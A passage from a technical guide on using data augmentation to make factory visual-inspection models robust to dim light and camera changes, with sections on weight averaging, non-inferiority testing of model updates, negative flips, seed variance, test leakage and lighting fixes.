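|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 → 74.9 | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 → 75.3 | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
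| Modern recipe | 80.7 → 79.5 | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |

The step takes only about 0.3 seconds of a 2,294-second pass. However, it lowers clean accuracy by more than a point in every row, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge a consistent trade-off. Combining models brought the ordinary version's clean accuracy back to 75.6%, but the published comparison doesn't include the combination's corruption error.

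The gains also shrank under real conditions. For networks that label every pixel of a street scene, the method added 2.3 to 6.3 points under simulated corruptions. On photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, four of six networks changed by 0.3 points or less, although one gained 3.8. A plant that prioritizes clean accuracy has better options to try first.

### Averaging the weights of two models

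Fine-tuning a large pretrained model, which means continuing its training on images of one's own task, usually makes it more accurate on that task but less robust. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning can keep both benefits. Their method, WiSE-FT, computes each weight as:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

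Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. They tested the method with CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images that can sort pictures into named classes without further training.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
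| Average of the two ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model did better on both tests than either of the two models it was made from. Averaging needs no extra training and produces a single model that runs at the usual speed. Trying another $\alpha$ requires only another test. On six further datasets, averaging improved accuracy under changed conditions by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered it by at most 0.3 points under the original ones. However, the test sets for changed conditions contain sketches, artworks and unusual photographs rather than blur or dim light, so a plant can't assume gains of this size.

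CLIP could also already recognize the ImageNet classes before fine-tuning, whereas no pretrained model comes with a class for scratched caps. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a workaround. The engineers first freeze the pretrained network and train only a final classifier on their own images. They then use this model as $\theta_0$ and a fully fine-tuned one as $\theta_1$.

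A plant could also average the weights of an ordinary model and one trained with augmentation, if both started from the same pretrained weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights gives results no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues cite evidence that two fine-tuned copies of a model can be averaged with little loss, but they didn't test this combination on inspection images. If the network uses batch normalisation, the engineers must recompute its stored statistics after averaging.

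Later work combines averaging with augmentation. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP on images with some regions masked and then averages the result with the original model. In a factory, the masks would have to avoid known defects.

### Does augmentation still help large pretrained models?

Large pretrained models are robust even before anyone adds augmentation. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision model from Meta with 7 billion weights that learned from unlabelled images. With the network frozen and a simple classifier on top, it reached 88.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet and a corruption error of 19.6, compared with 87.3% and 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. Li and colleagues found that the web images used to train such models may contain corruptions similar to those in the test, so the corruption score probably overstates the models' robustness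 to unfamiliar changes.

Fine-tuning on altered images can still add robustness to the specific changes those images imitate. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of a pretrained transformer on 10,000 images with one of three levels of blur or noise. Despite its title, the study used no adversarial attacks. The blur-tuned copies improved on blurred images and the noise-tuned ones on noisy images, but neither improved noticeably on the other kind. Clean accuracy barely changed. This is an argument for imitating the changes found in a plant's survey rather than relying on one alteration to protect against everything.

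Strong alterations can also do harm at this stage. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) used strong augmentation while pretraining a model on microscope images, but changed brightness by only 5% during fine-tuning. Stronger alterations lowered accuracy on the validation images and on datasets the model hadn't trained on.

One contest entry suggests the opposite. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) describes a team that fine-tuned a large DINOv3 model with distortions on half of the training images, then used stronger distortions to make it more robust. The team also added training data during this process, so the entry doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

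Performance can also depend on how much of the network is fine-tuned. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA for finding edited regions in photographs. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A medium-sized model had an F1 score of 0.780 with the better LoRA setting and 0.726 with full fine-tuning. When training data were scarce, full fine-tuning collapsed. The largest LoRA model also did best under every type of image distortion tested.

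None of these experiments compares the same DINOv3 inspection model with and without augmentation. A reasonable starting point is to keep DINOv3 frozen or adapt it with LoRA, and to train one model with mild versions of the surveyed augmentations and an otherwise identical model without them. If the two perform equally well in dim light, the plant can leave the augmentation out.

### Choosing settings without self-deception

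The best settings can't be chosen from clean accuracy alone. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at two learning rates, ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy under changed conditions differed by as much as 8. Averaging clean and robust accuracy can also mislead, because a large gain in dim light can outweigh a small but costly rise in misses on ordinary days. When Siedel and colleagues tuned their training, the two accuracies peaked at different settings.

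The engineers should therefore record misses and false rejects separately for ordinary images and for each capture change. They should take these counts from real photographs of the first group of survey parts, which is reserved for tuning. Images made with the augmentation program would create test overlap and favour the strongest setting.

It also helps to leave one capture change out of both the augmentation and the tuning, to test how the model handles unfamiliar conditions. Choosing that change takes some care, because augmentation can help with changes it doesn't include. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, geometric alterations with no motion blur still made models much better at handling it.

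Trying many settings also makes the best result look better than it is, because the winning model is partly lucky. Suppose ten models all have a true miss rate of 4%, and each inspects 100 defective parts. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would miss only 1.3 parts on average, instead of the 4 expected from its true miss rate. Models tested on the same parts tend to make some of the same errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

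This is another reason to keep the second group of survey parts for the final test. If the engineers change a setting based on that group's results and test again, the group has become a validation set, and they need new parts for the final test.

### A compact experiment

A plant can test the main choices with 20 training runs. All of them use the same training photographs, pretrained weights and number of passes.

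| Training | Strength, as a share of the limit from the visibility check | Images altered | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained baseline | None beyond the present recipe | – | 5 |
| Mild | One quarter | Half | 5 |
| Medium | One half | Half | 5 |
| Strong | Full | Half | 5 |

The baseline must be a newly trained model because the one in service may have been trained on older photographs or for less time. If the augmented models were compared with the old one, the effects of those differences could be mistaken for effects of augmentation.

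The five runs of each version differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the order of the images and the random alterations. They show how much results vary by chance in training, but they don't make up for having few defective parts, since every run uses the same ones. If an ordinary run takes two hours and an augmented one takes 1.27 times as long, as with PRIME, all 20 runs take about 48 hours on one graphics processor.

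Each model gets its own threshold, set as before to reject about 1% of fresh good parts. The engineers then count errors on the validation group, which on the example line has 150 good and 50 defective parts. The averages over five runs might look like this:

| Training | Misses, ordinary light | False rejects, ordinary light | Misses, dim light | False rejects, dim light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained baseline | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 22.0 |
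| Mild | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 12.2 |
| Medium | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Strong | 3.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

In this invented example, medium strength removes three-quarters of the false rejects in dim light. Full strength removes only 1.4 more false rejects and adds about two misses in either light. The medium version's extra 0.2 misses in ordinary light are one miss across five runs, too few to distinguish from chance.

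The engineers can then try two additions to the medium version that need little compute: ending its training with a short run on unaltered images, and averaging its weights with the baseline's. They should keep an addition only if it reduces misses in ordinary light and preserves the gain in dim light.

Only one model goes into service, and picking the best of the five runs would make the choice depend partly on luck again. The engineers should decide before training which seed they will use, then take that run of the chosen version and fix its threshold. They should open the second group of photographs only after that, for the statistical comparison with the baseline.

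## Testing that ordinary performance has not been lost

The second group of survey parts contains 150 good parts and 50 defective ones. These are enough to confirm a large drop in false rejects in dim light, but far too few to show that the new model misses no more defects than the old one in ordinary light.

Suppose the old model misses one of the 50 defective parts and the new model misses four others. The usual test for comparing two models on the same images is McNemar's test, which uses only the images that one model judged correctly and the other wrongly. Here there are five such images, and the new model got four of them wrong. Five coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time, so the test finds no significant difference, although the new model missed four times as many parts. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the miss rate runs roughly from −2.6 to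 +14.6 points. At the upper end, the new model would miss 29 more parts a day on the example line.

A non-significant result is compatible with no difference, but it may be equally compatible with a serious loss. Treating such a result as proof of equivalence is a common mistake in medicine too. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports that either investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had failed to find a difference.

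Weaker evidence makes it easier to release a harmful update by mistake. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two release rules. The first blocks an update only when the data prove harm, while the second releases it only when the data rule out harm beyond a set limit. In one worked case, the update lowered the average score by 0.20, four times the permitted loss of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.10. The first rule would release this update 56% of the time and the second 0.08% of the time.

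### The non-inferiority test

The second rule is a non-inferiority test. It starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by more than a fixed margin, as *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, and the data have to overturn that assumption. For an inspection model, the procedure is:

1. Before anyone sees the results, the plant sets one margin for misses and another for false rejects.
2. Both models, with their thresholds fixed, judge the same images.
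3. For each type of error, the engineers calculate the increase in the error rate and its 95% confidence interval.
4. The new model passes only if the upper end of each interval is below its margin.

Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new model gets wrong, $c$ the number that only the old model gets wrong, and $n$ the total. The increase and the upper end of its interval are approximately:

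$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{upper end} = \hat{\Delta} + \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The plant needs two margins because a single margin on accuracy could hide extra misses, as in the earlier examples.

Each margin should reflect what the errors cost. On the example line, a margin of 1 point for misses allows up to two more missed parts a day, beyond the present four. A margin of 0.2 points for false rejects allows about 40 more a day. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a review. On the example line, a 2-point margin for misses would allow them to double, from four a day to eight.

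It helps to record the reasons for a margin along with its value. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) gives three reasons for using a margin of 0.005 in AUROC to compare heart-disease screening models. One is that retraining with a different random seed changes the result by about that much.

The table shows two possible results for the example line after 16 days, during which it produces 3,200 defective parts.

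| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Missed only by the new model | 66 | 70 |
| Missed only by the old model | 58 | 58 |
| Increase in the miss rate | 0.25 points | 0.38 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.43 to 0.93 | −0.32 to 1.07 |
| Ordinary significance test | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Non-inferiority test, 1-point margin | Pass | Fail |

The second model may be perfectly good, but the plant doesn't have enough evidence to release it.

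### How many images the test needs

The number of images depends on how often the two models differ. Each image adds 1 to the count if only the new model is wrong, subtracts 1 if only the old model is wrong, and otherwise adds nothing. If the models are equally good, the average is zero and the variance is $d$, the share of images on which exactly one of them is right. The measured increase then has a standard error of $\sqrt{d/n}$. For an 80% chance that the upper end of the interval stays below the margin $m$, the margin must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives:

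$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

| Error | Disagreement $d$ | Margin $m$ | Images needed | Production needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 4% | 1 point | 3,136 defective | 16 days |
| Misses | 4% | 0.5 points | 12,544 defective | 63 days |
| Misses | 2% | 1 point | 1,568 defective | 8 days |
| False rejects | 1% | 0.2 points | 19,600 good | 1 day |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of images required. The false-reject test needs the most images but takes only a day, because nearly all parts are good.

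A disagreement $d$ of 4% on defective parts is a cautious assumption. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the disagreement between two tests with independent errors as the upper limit for planning. For two models that each miss 2%, this limit is 3.92%. Models trained on mostly the same photographs will probably miss some of the same parts, which lowers $d$. The engineers can estimate $d$ by running both models on a small set of defective parts from the tuning group.

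The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the new model is exactly as good as the old one. If its true miss rate is half a point higher than the old one's, only half of the 1-point margin is left, and the test needs about 12,500 defective images instead of 3,136. A variant in the protocol of a dental trial, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, adds the margin to $d$, which raises the number for the example line to about 3,900 at the same confidence and power.

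The new model also has to pass both tests. If an equally good model has an 80% chance of passing each, it has a 64% chance of passing both. Raising the chance of passing both to 80% takes about 31% more images of each kind, or roughly 4,100 defective and 25,800 good.

### A new threshold for the new model

Before the test, the engineers need to set a separate threshold for the new model, as in the 20-run experiment. Suppose the old model flags parts that score above 0.60, and the new model gives all parts, good and defective, slightly lower scores. With the old threshold, the new model might reject only 0.2% of good parts but miss 6% of defective ones, and the engineers might conclude that augmentation had hidden the defects. With a threshold of 0.48, the same model might reject 1% of good parts and miss 2% of defective ones.

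Setting the threshold accurately takes many images. If the engineers choose the score that 1% of $k$ good parts exceed, the true false-reject rate varies around 1% with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99/k}$. For 300 parts, this is 0.57 percentage points, almost three times the 0.2-point margin, so chance error in the threshold could make a good model fail. With a full day's 19,800 good parts, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 points.

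Inspectors don't have to examine all 20,000 parts made that day, because only the highest scores affect the threshold. They can sort the parts by score and work down from the top until they find 198 good ones. At the example model's error rates, this means examining about 394 parts, half of them defective. They repeat this for the other model, because some of its highest-scoring parts will be different.

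The photographs for this step must not come from the training set or the test set, because tuning on the test images inflates the result, as with Presorted Good at 2%.

If the old model's threshold has been in use for a long time, the plant should make two comparisons. To decide whether to replace the old model, it should test that model at its current threshold, since that is the setup the new model would replace. To measure the effect of augmentation, the engineers should compare the new model with the retrained baseline, setting both thresholds on the same fresh images.

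### When defects are too rare

A small test sometimes ends with no misses at all, which sounds more reassuring than it is. The calculation is the one behind Deng's 299 good parts: with a true miss rate of $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent defective parts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the rule of three:

$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the system misses none of 50 defective parts, the plant can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 6%, or 12 missed parts a day on the example line. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 defective parts without a miss. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one miss and 6.3 after two.

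The same rule works for comparing two models. If, in a sample of 300 defective parts, the new model catches every part that the old one catches, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 1 percentage point higher. The interval in the non-inferiority test is stricter, because it leaves only a 2.5% chance that the true increase exceeds its upper limit. This shortcut only suits models that hardly differ. If the new model misses 0.2% of the defective parts that the old one catches, it has a 55% chance of making no such misses in a sample of 300. If it misses 2%, the chance is about 0.2%.

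Inspectors can also save a lot of work by examining only the parts on which the models disagree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that when two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the image cannot affect the difference in their error rates. In tests on recorded data, updates that required labelling needed a median of 327 labels with this approach, compared with 2,906 when images were chosen at random.

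On the example line, the models would disagree on about 198 good parts and 8 defective ones a day. Over 16 days, inspectors would examine only these parts, about 3,300 instead of 320,000. Inspecting the disagreements gives the difference in missed parts per day, so the margin can be stated as two parts a day without knowing how many defective parts the line made. This method doesn't shorten the 16 days, and it can't reveal defects that both models miss.

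Balachandran also approves some updates without any labels, when the models disagree too rarely for the difference to matter. This is unlikely to help with misses, because two extra missed parts a day are only 0.01% of production, while the models on the example line disagree on about 1% of parts.

Examining disagreements also avoids a bias in archives of rejected parts. If the plant kept only the defective parts that the old model flagged, the archive contains none of the old model's misses. The old model then appears to catch every defect, and the new one can only match it or do worse.

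Engineers can also use fewer images by stopping the test as soon as the answer is clear. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) simulated tests of whether a new model was at least 2 points better than the current one. Stopping early required, on average, 63% as many examples as a test of fixed size. This requires a method designed for repeated checks, such as the one Balachandran uses. If engineers calculate an ordinary confidence interval daily and stop the first time it falls inside the margin, they will approve bad models more often than the stated error rate implies.

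If defects are still too rare, the plant can accept a wider margin before the test, or add parts that staff have damaged on purpose and report those results separately. Otherwise it should keep the old model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the update failed the non-inferiority test every time because there were too few images, so the old model stayed in place even in a series where the update had improved average accuracy.

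### Defect types and product variants

A model can pass the test for misses and still fail badly on one defect type. If 5% of defective parts have hairline cracks and the share of cracks missed rises from 2% to 20%, the overall miss rate increases by only 0.9 points, within the 1-point margin. The same can happen with a product variant that the plant makes only one day a week.

The plant should therefore list the types and variants that matter before the test and give each one its own margin. Zhang and colleagues show that requiring every group to pass doesn't require a stricter confidence level in each. A new model that is unacceptable for hairline cracks can be released only if the hairline crack test wrongly passes it, and the probability of that doesn't depend on how many other tests there are.

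Good models fail more often when they must pass a separate test for each defect type. Suppose a new model is as good as the old one on all of ten defect types and has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many images of each type. Baitieva and colleagues note that real production lines can have more than 20 defect types, while most recent datasets have four or five.

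Few plants can collect enough parts to test every defect type with a 1-point margin. If 50 of the 200 defective parts a day have scratches, collecting the required 3,136 scratched parts takes 63 days. A 5-point margin requires only 126, which the line produces in three days. The smaller test wouldn't detect a small loss, but it would very probably catch a model that misses a third of all scratches. Safety-critical defects need the 1-point margin, even if the test takes months.

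Picking the best of many models biases this test too. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 models that were all slightly too harmful to release, at least one passed an uncorrected test 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of models reduced this to 3.0%.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Even a model that passes will make some new mistakes. In the first case in the table of results, the miss rate rose by only 0.25 points, but the new model missed 66 parts that the old one would have caught. These are negative flips, images that the old model judged correctly and the new one judges wrongly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as:

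$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\text{new model wrong on image } i \text{ and old model right}\big)$$

Positive flips are the reverse. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so many flips of both kinds can cancel out. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but their answers differed on 10.4% of the images. If about half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would turn about 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong without changing the accuracy.

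Negative flips occurred even when both models started from the same pretrained weights. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network twice on photographs of plants and animals, 7.8% of the images were negative flips. *ELODI* (2022) reports that negative flips typically include mistakes made with high confidence, so not all of them are borderline cases.

Updates meant to improve robustness can also introduce errors on clean images that the old model classified correctly, even when the overall clean error falls. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Replacing one model with another lowered the clean error from 13.14% to 12.89% and slightly lowered the error on attacked images. However, on 3.58% of the clean images, the new model was wrong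 where the old one had been right.

A plant should review its negative flips before release, starting with the missed defects. On the example line, three-quarters of the defective parts have dents, so if flips were equally likely for every defect, about 50 of the 66 missed defects would be dents and 16 would be scratches. If 40 were scratches, the engineers should suspect that the augmentation is hiding them. They should also count the flips between two baselines retrained with different seeds, because retraining alone causes many flips.

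Training can reduce negative flips by keeping the new model close to the old one. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the two models' outputs, with six times as much weight on training images that the old model got right. On ImageNet, this lowered the negative flip rate of a ResNet-18 from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised its error rate only from 30.29% to 30.47%. With 21 times the weight instead of six, the error rate rose to 33.55% and the flip rate to 6.94%.

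The penalty can also undo the robustness that retraining was meant to add. When Angioni and colleagues used it in the replacement just described, negative flips fell from 3.58% to 1.02%, but the error on attacked images rose from 40.65% to 72.95%. Their own method, which includes attacked images in the training, reduced negative flips to 1.76%, with an error of 41.55% on attacked images. These tests used attacks rather than capture changes, but a plant that adds such a penalty should still train on altered images as well as ordinary ones, and then repeat its tests in dim light.

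### How much depends on the random seed

The random seed affects robustness much more than clean accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with identical settings except for the seed.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
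| Strongest brightness change | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Strongest motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Strongest contrast change | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Strongest pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' clean accuracy barely predicted which of them would do best on the altered images. In a second experiment, the researchers trained ten models with different random seeds to detect eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that wasn't in the training set. The results varied more between seeds on that camera than on the standard test images. A plant that replaces its camera could likewise find that two models that performed equally well on the old camera perform differently on the new one.

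On ordinary images, most of the variation in measured accuracy between seeds comes from the limited size of the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.15 points on the test set, but would be only about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of such images.

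Retraining until a model gets a good clean score is therefore mostly a waste of time. The random seed could also explain many small published gains. According to *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), the seed alone could account for a 0.5-point difference on CIFAR-10.

Jordan found two exceptions. True accuracy varied several times as much between seeds on changed images, such as sketches of the ImageNet classes, as on ordinary ones. Fine-tuning a large language model on a small task also gave unstable results, with true accuracy varying by about 2 points, ten times as much as for a smaller version. A plant that fine-tunes a large vision model on a few hundred photographs should check for similar instability.

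Augmentation itself may make training more consistent. Jordan compared training without augmentation to training with augmentation on only a fifth of the images. Both gave an average accuracy of about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as high without augmentation.

A supplier needs results from several random seeds to support a claim that a training method preserves accuracy, but a plant about to install a particular model needs to test that model, in ordinary light and under each capture change. Retraining with a new seed produces a different model, so the plant needs to repeat the test even if the settings are the same.

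### Leaks and repeated photographs

All these calculations assume that the test images are independent and that the model has never encountered them. Both assumptions are easy to break by accident, especially with a small collection of photographs.

In the master's thesis *Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line*, Ashraf (2026) tested a detector on polished steel sleeves, using only 10 good images and 53 defective ones. An early version of the test set also included some training images by accident as good examples, and the AUROC was substantially higher. Ashraf then moved training images into the test set on purpose and got the same effect, because the detector gave very low anomaly scores to images it had trained on.

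Adding even a few training images to the test set can raise the AUROC without any change to the detector. For example, if a detector has an AUROC of 80% on a test set with 10 good images, adding five good training images that score below every defective image raises it to 86.7%.

Augmentation adds another way for test data to leak into the training set. If engineers make ten altered copies of every photograph and then divide the copies at random, almost every test image will have a slightly darker or tilted version in the training set. They have to divide the parts between the training and test sets first, then augment only the training set. All photographs of a part must stay in the same set, including those taken on other days or by a second camera.

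Test images can also influence a model without being in its training set. Baitieva and colleagues criticise the common practice of stopping training when the test score is highest. They instead chose the stopping point using a held-out tenth of the training data, and one detector's AUROC rose from 68.4% to 82.5%. Since the stopping point can make that much difference, choosing it on the test images could seriously inflate the result. They also warn against cropping test images to the centre, which can reduce false rejects on a benchmark but would hide defects near the edge of a real part.

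Repeated photographs cause a different error, because they make the test look larger than it is. Suppose the engineers photograph 640 defective parts five times each and count 3,200 images. If a model misses a scratch in one photograph, it will probably miss it in the other four. With $k$ photographs per part and a correlation of $r$ between the results for the same part, the effective number of images is:

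$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the 3,200 photographs provide about as much information as 760 independent ones, a quarter of what the test needs. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) covers non-inferiority tests for grouped data like these. A practical method is to draw parts at random with replacement, keeping all the photographs of each part together, then recalculate the difference between the models, and repeat both steps a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval that accounts for the correlation between photographs of the same part.

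Different parts can be near-duplicates too. A chipped die may leave the same scratch on 150 caps in a row, and a model that misses one will probably miss them all. Sixteen days of production might supply 3,200 defective parts but only a few dozen separate faults. The engineers should record the batch and likely cause of each defect, and resample by cause instead of by part. If one chipped die accounts for most of the scratches, the plant needs to collect images over more weeks of production, because more photographs of the same scratch add almost no information.

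## Comparing augmentation with other remedies

Tests may show that an augmented model is slightly worse than the old one in ordinary light and much better in dim light. Whether a plant should install it depends on how often the lamps are dim, what each kind of error costs, and whether better lamps or a second threshold would solve the problem with less risk.

### When a loss in ordinary light pays off

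Suppose augmentation lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on ordinary images and raises it by 10 points on altered ones. If $p$ is the share of altered images, overall accuracy improves when:

$$10\,p > 0.5\,(1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{0.5}{10.5} \approx 4.8\%$$

On the example line, the new model would make 100 more errors on an ordinary day and 2,000 fewer on a dim one. It would reduce total errors if the lamps are dim on more than one day in 21.

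This treats all errors as equally costly. Now suppose that a miss costs as much as 50 false rejects, and that the new model misses $m$ more parts a day in either light. The total error counts are the same as before. Measured in false rejects, the new model costs $100 + 49m$ more on an ordinary day and saves $2{,}000 - 49m$ on a dim one, so the break-even share is:

$$p = \frac{100+49m}{2{,}100}$$

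| Change in misses a day | Extra cost, ordinary day | Saving, dim day | Break-even share of dim days |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2,098 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| +4 | 296 | 1,804 | 14.1% |
| +10 | 590 | 1,510 | 28.1% |
| +20 | 1,080 | 1,020 | 51.4% |
| +41 | 2,109 | −9 | Never pays |

The break-even share is three times as high with four extra misses as with none, although accuracy is the same. In the first row, the new model makes 102 more false rejects on an ordinary day but two fewer misses, so it is worth installing almost anywhere. The non-inferiority margin still applies, so a plant that allows at most two extra misses a day should reject the model with four, no matter how often the lamps are dim.

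Few plants know the share of altered images exactly. If a plant's log shows dim lighting on 12 of the last 60 days, the best estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 32%. That range is narrow enough to accept the model with no extra misses and reject the one with 20. The model with four extra misses, however, could produce anywhere from 65 more false rejects a day than the old model to 376 fewer. The true range is probably wider, because lamps that are dim one day are usually still dim the next, so the days are not independent. The plant can keep a longer log or try milder augmentation, since the share matters less as the loss on ordinary images shrinks.

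The break-even share for the same method can vary widely between datasets. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors on clean images and on the same images with strong noise, blur, brightness or contrast changes. One was GNL, which builds on RD4AD and trains with augmentation. On MVTec AD, GNL's AUROC was 0.5 points below RD4AD's on clean images and 10.6 points above it on corrupted ones, for a break-even share of 4.6%. On Real-IAD, a set of 30 products, GNL lost 2.7 points on clean images and gained 4.1 on corrupted ones, for a break-even share of 40%.

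These shares are only illustrative, because AUROC doesn't count errors. GNL's training also includes automatic contrast adjustment, which overlaps with the contrast test. Excluding that test raises the break-even share on MVTec AD to about 8%.

### Fixing the light, the housing and the camera

On the example line, dim lamps cause an average of 554 extra false rejects a day. If inspectors take one minute to recheck each one, that adds up to more than nine hours of work a day, and the wages saved by preventing it would soon pay for new lamps. The knocked camera adds about an hour of rechecking a day, so a stiffer bracket may be worthwhile too.

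Better image capture can also preserve detail that no training method can recover. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) describes how hard it is to photograph blades whose curved surfaces concentrate the light. Reflections can hide a defect or look like one. Controlled lighting limits reflections and stray light, and a bright enough scene lets the camera use a lower sensitivity, which reduces sensor noise.

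Automatic exposure can reduce the effect of changing light on accuracy, but it doesn't replace steady light. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) compared several models with the lighting on and off and found that accuracy differed by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure and by up to 18.2 points with fixed manual settings. Locking the exposure can therefore increase errors if the light still varies. The images that looked best to people didn't always give the best predictions, so engineers should choose the exposure by counting the model's errors.

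Another approach is to adjust the camera for each scene. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduces Lens, a method that does this. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), Lens takes several photographs and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. A fast production line may not leave time for several exposures. Choosing by confidence is also risky in inspection, because the model may be very confident that a part is good when glare hides a scratch.

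A light meter helps keep the lighting constant. *Generalization Gap in Data Augmentation* (2024) used one to set repeatable light levels, with two lamps at 45 degrees on either side of the object. A plant can record the reading when it sets up the model and check the lighting against it at the start of every shift.

If these repairs restore the original conditions, the model's decisions on ordinary images stay the same. A different type of lamp changes how ordinary images look, so the plant must reset the threshold and retest the model. Better image capture can't help when the parts change, for example when a new batch of metal is glossier.

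### Real photographs and separate thresholds

Engineers can add real photographs taken under the changed conditions to the training set. These photographs capture effects that simulated images miss. However, the retrained model, like an augmented one, may do worse on ordinary images, so it needs the same non-inferiority test. A supervised model also needs photographs of defective parts under each condition.

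Setting a separate threshold for each condition leaves the model and its ordinary threshold unchanged. This corrects shifted scores but does not restore lost separation between the scores of good and defective parts. The plant needs a reliable way to detect the current condition, such as a light sensor, and, by Deng's rule, at least 299 images of good parts for each threshold.

Resetting the decision threshold can leave much of the loss uncorrected. In tests by Liao and colleagues, PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 98.8% on clean images to 80.2% with noise and 60.9% with low contrast. They scored each corruption separately, so a new threshold would not raise either figure. They explain that a change in conditions raises the scores of normal and defective patches unevenly.

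### Adapting the detector to new images

RoDA, the method that Liao and colleagues propose, adjusts a PatchCore-style detector with a small set of unlabelled images from the new conditions. It first matches the new patches to the stored normal ones so that the total distance is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert z_i-m_j\rVert$$

Here $z_i$ is a new patch, $m_j$ is a stored one, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the weight of the match between them. Every new patch must receive the same total weight, and so must every stored patch. The program then adjusts only the scale and offset of the network's batch normalisation to bring matched patches closer together.

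The new images may contain defects. Because every patch must match something, the program could match a scratch to normal metal and teach the detector to accept it. RoDA therefore keeps only the strongest match for each patch. It also adapts on altered copies of the new images, such as 90-degree rotations. In one test, adding these copies cut the number of defective patches with a match from 176 of 376 to 61.

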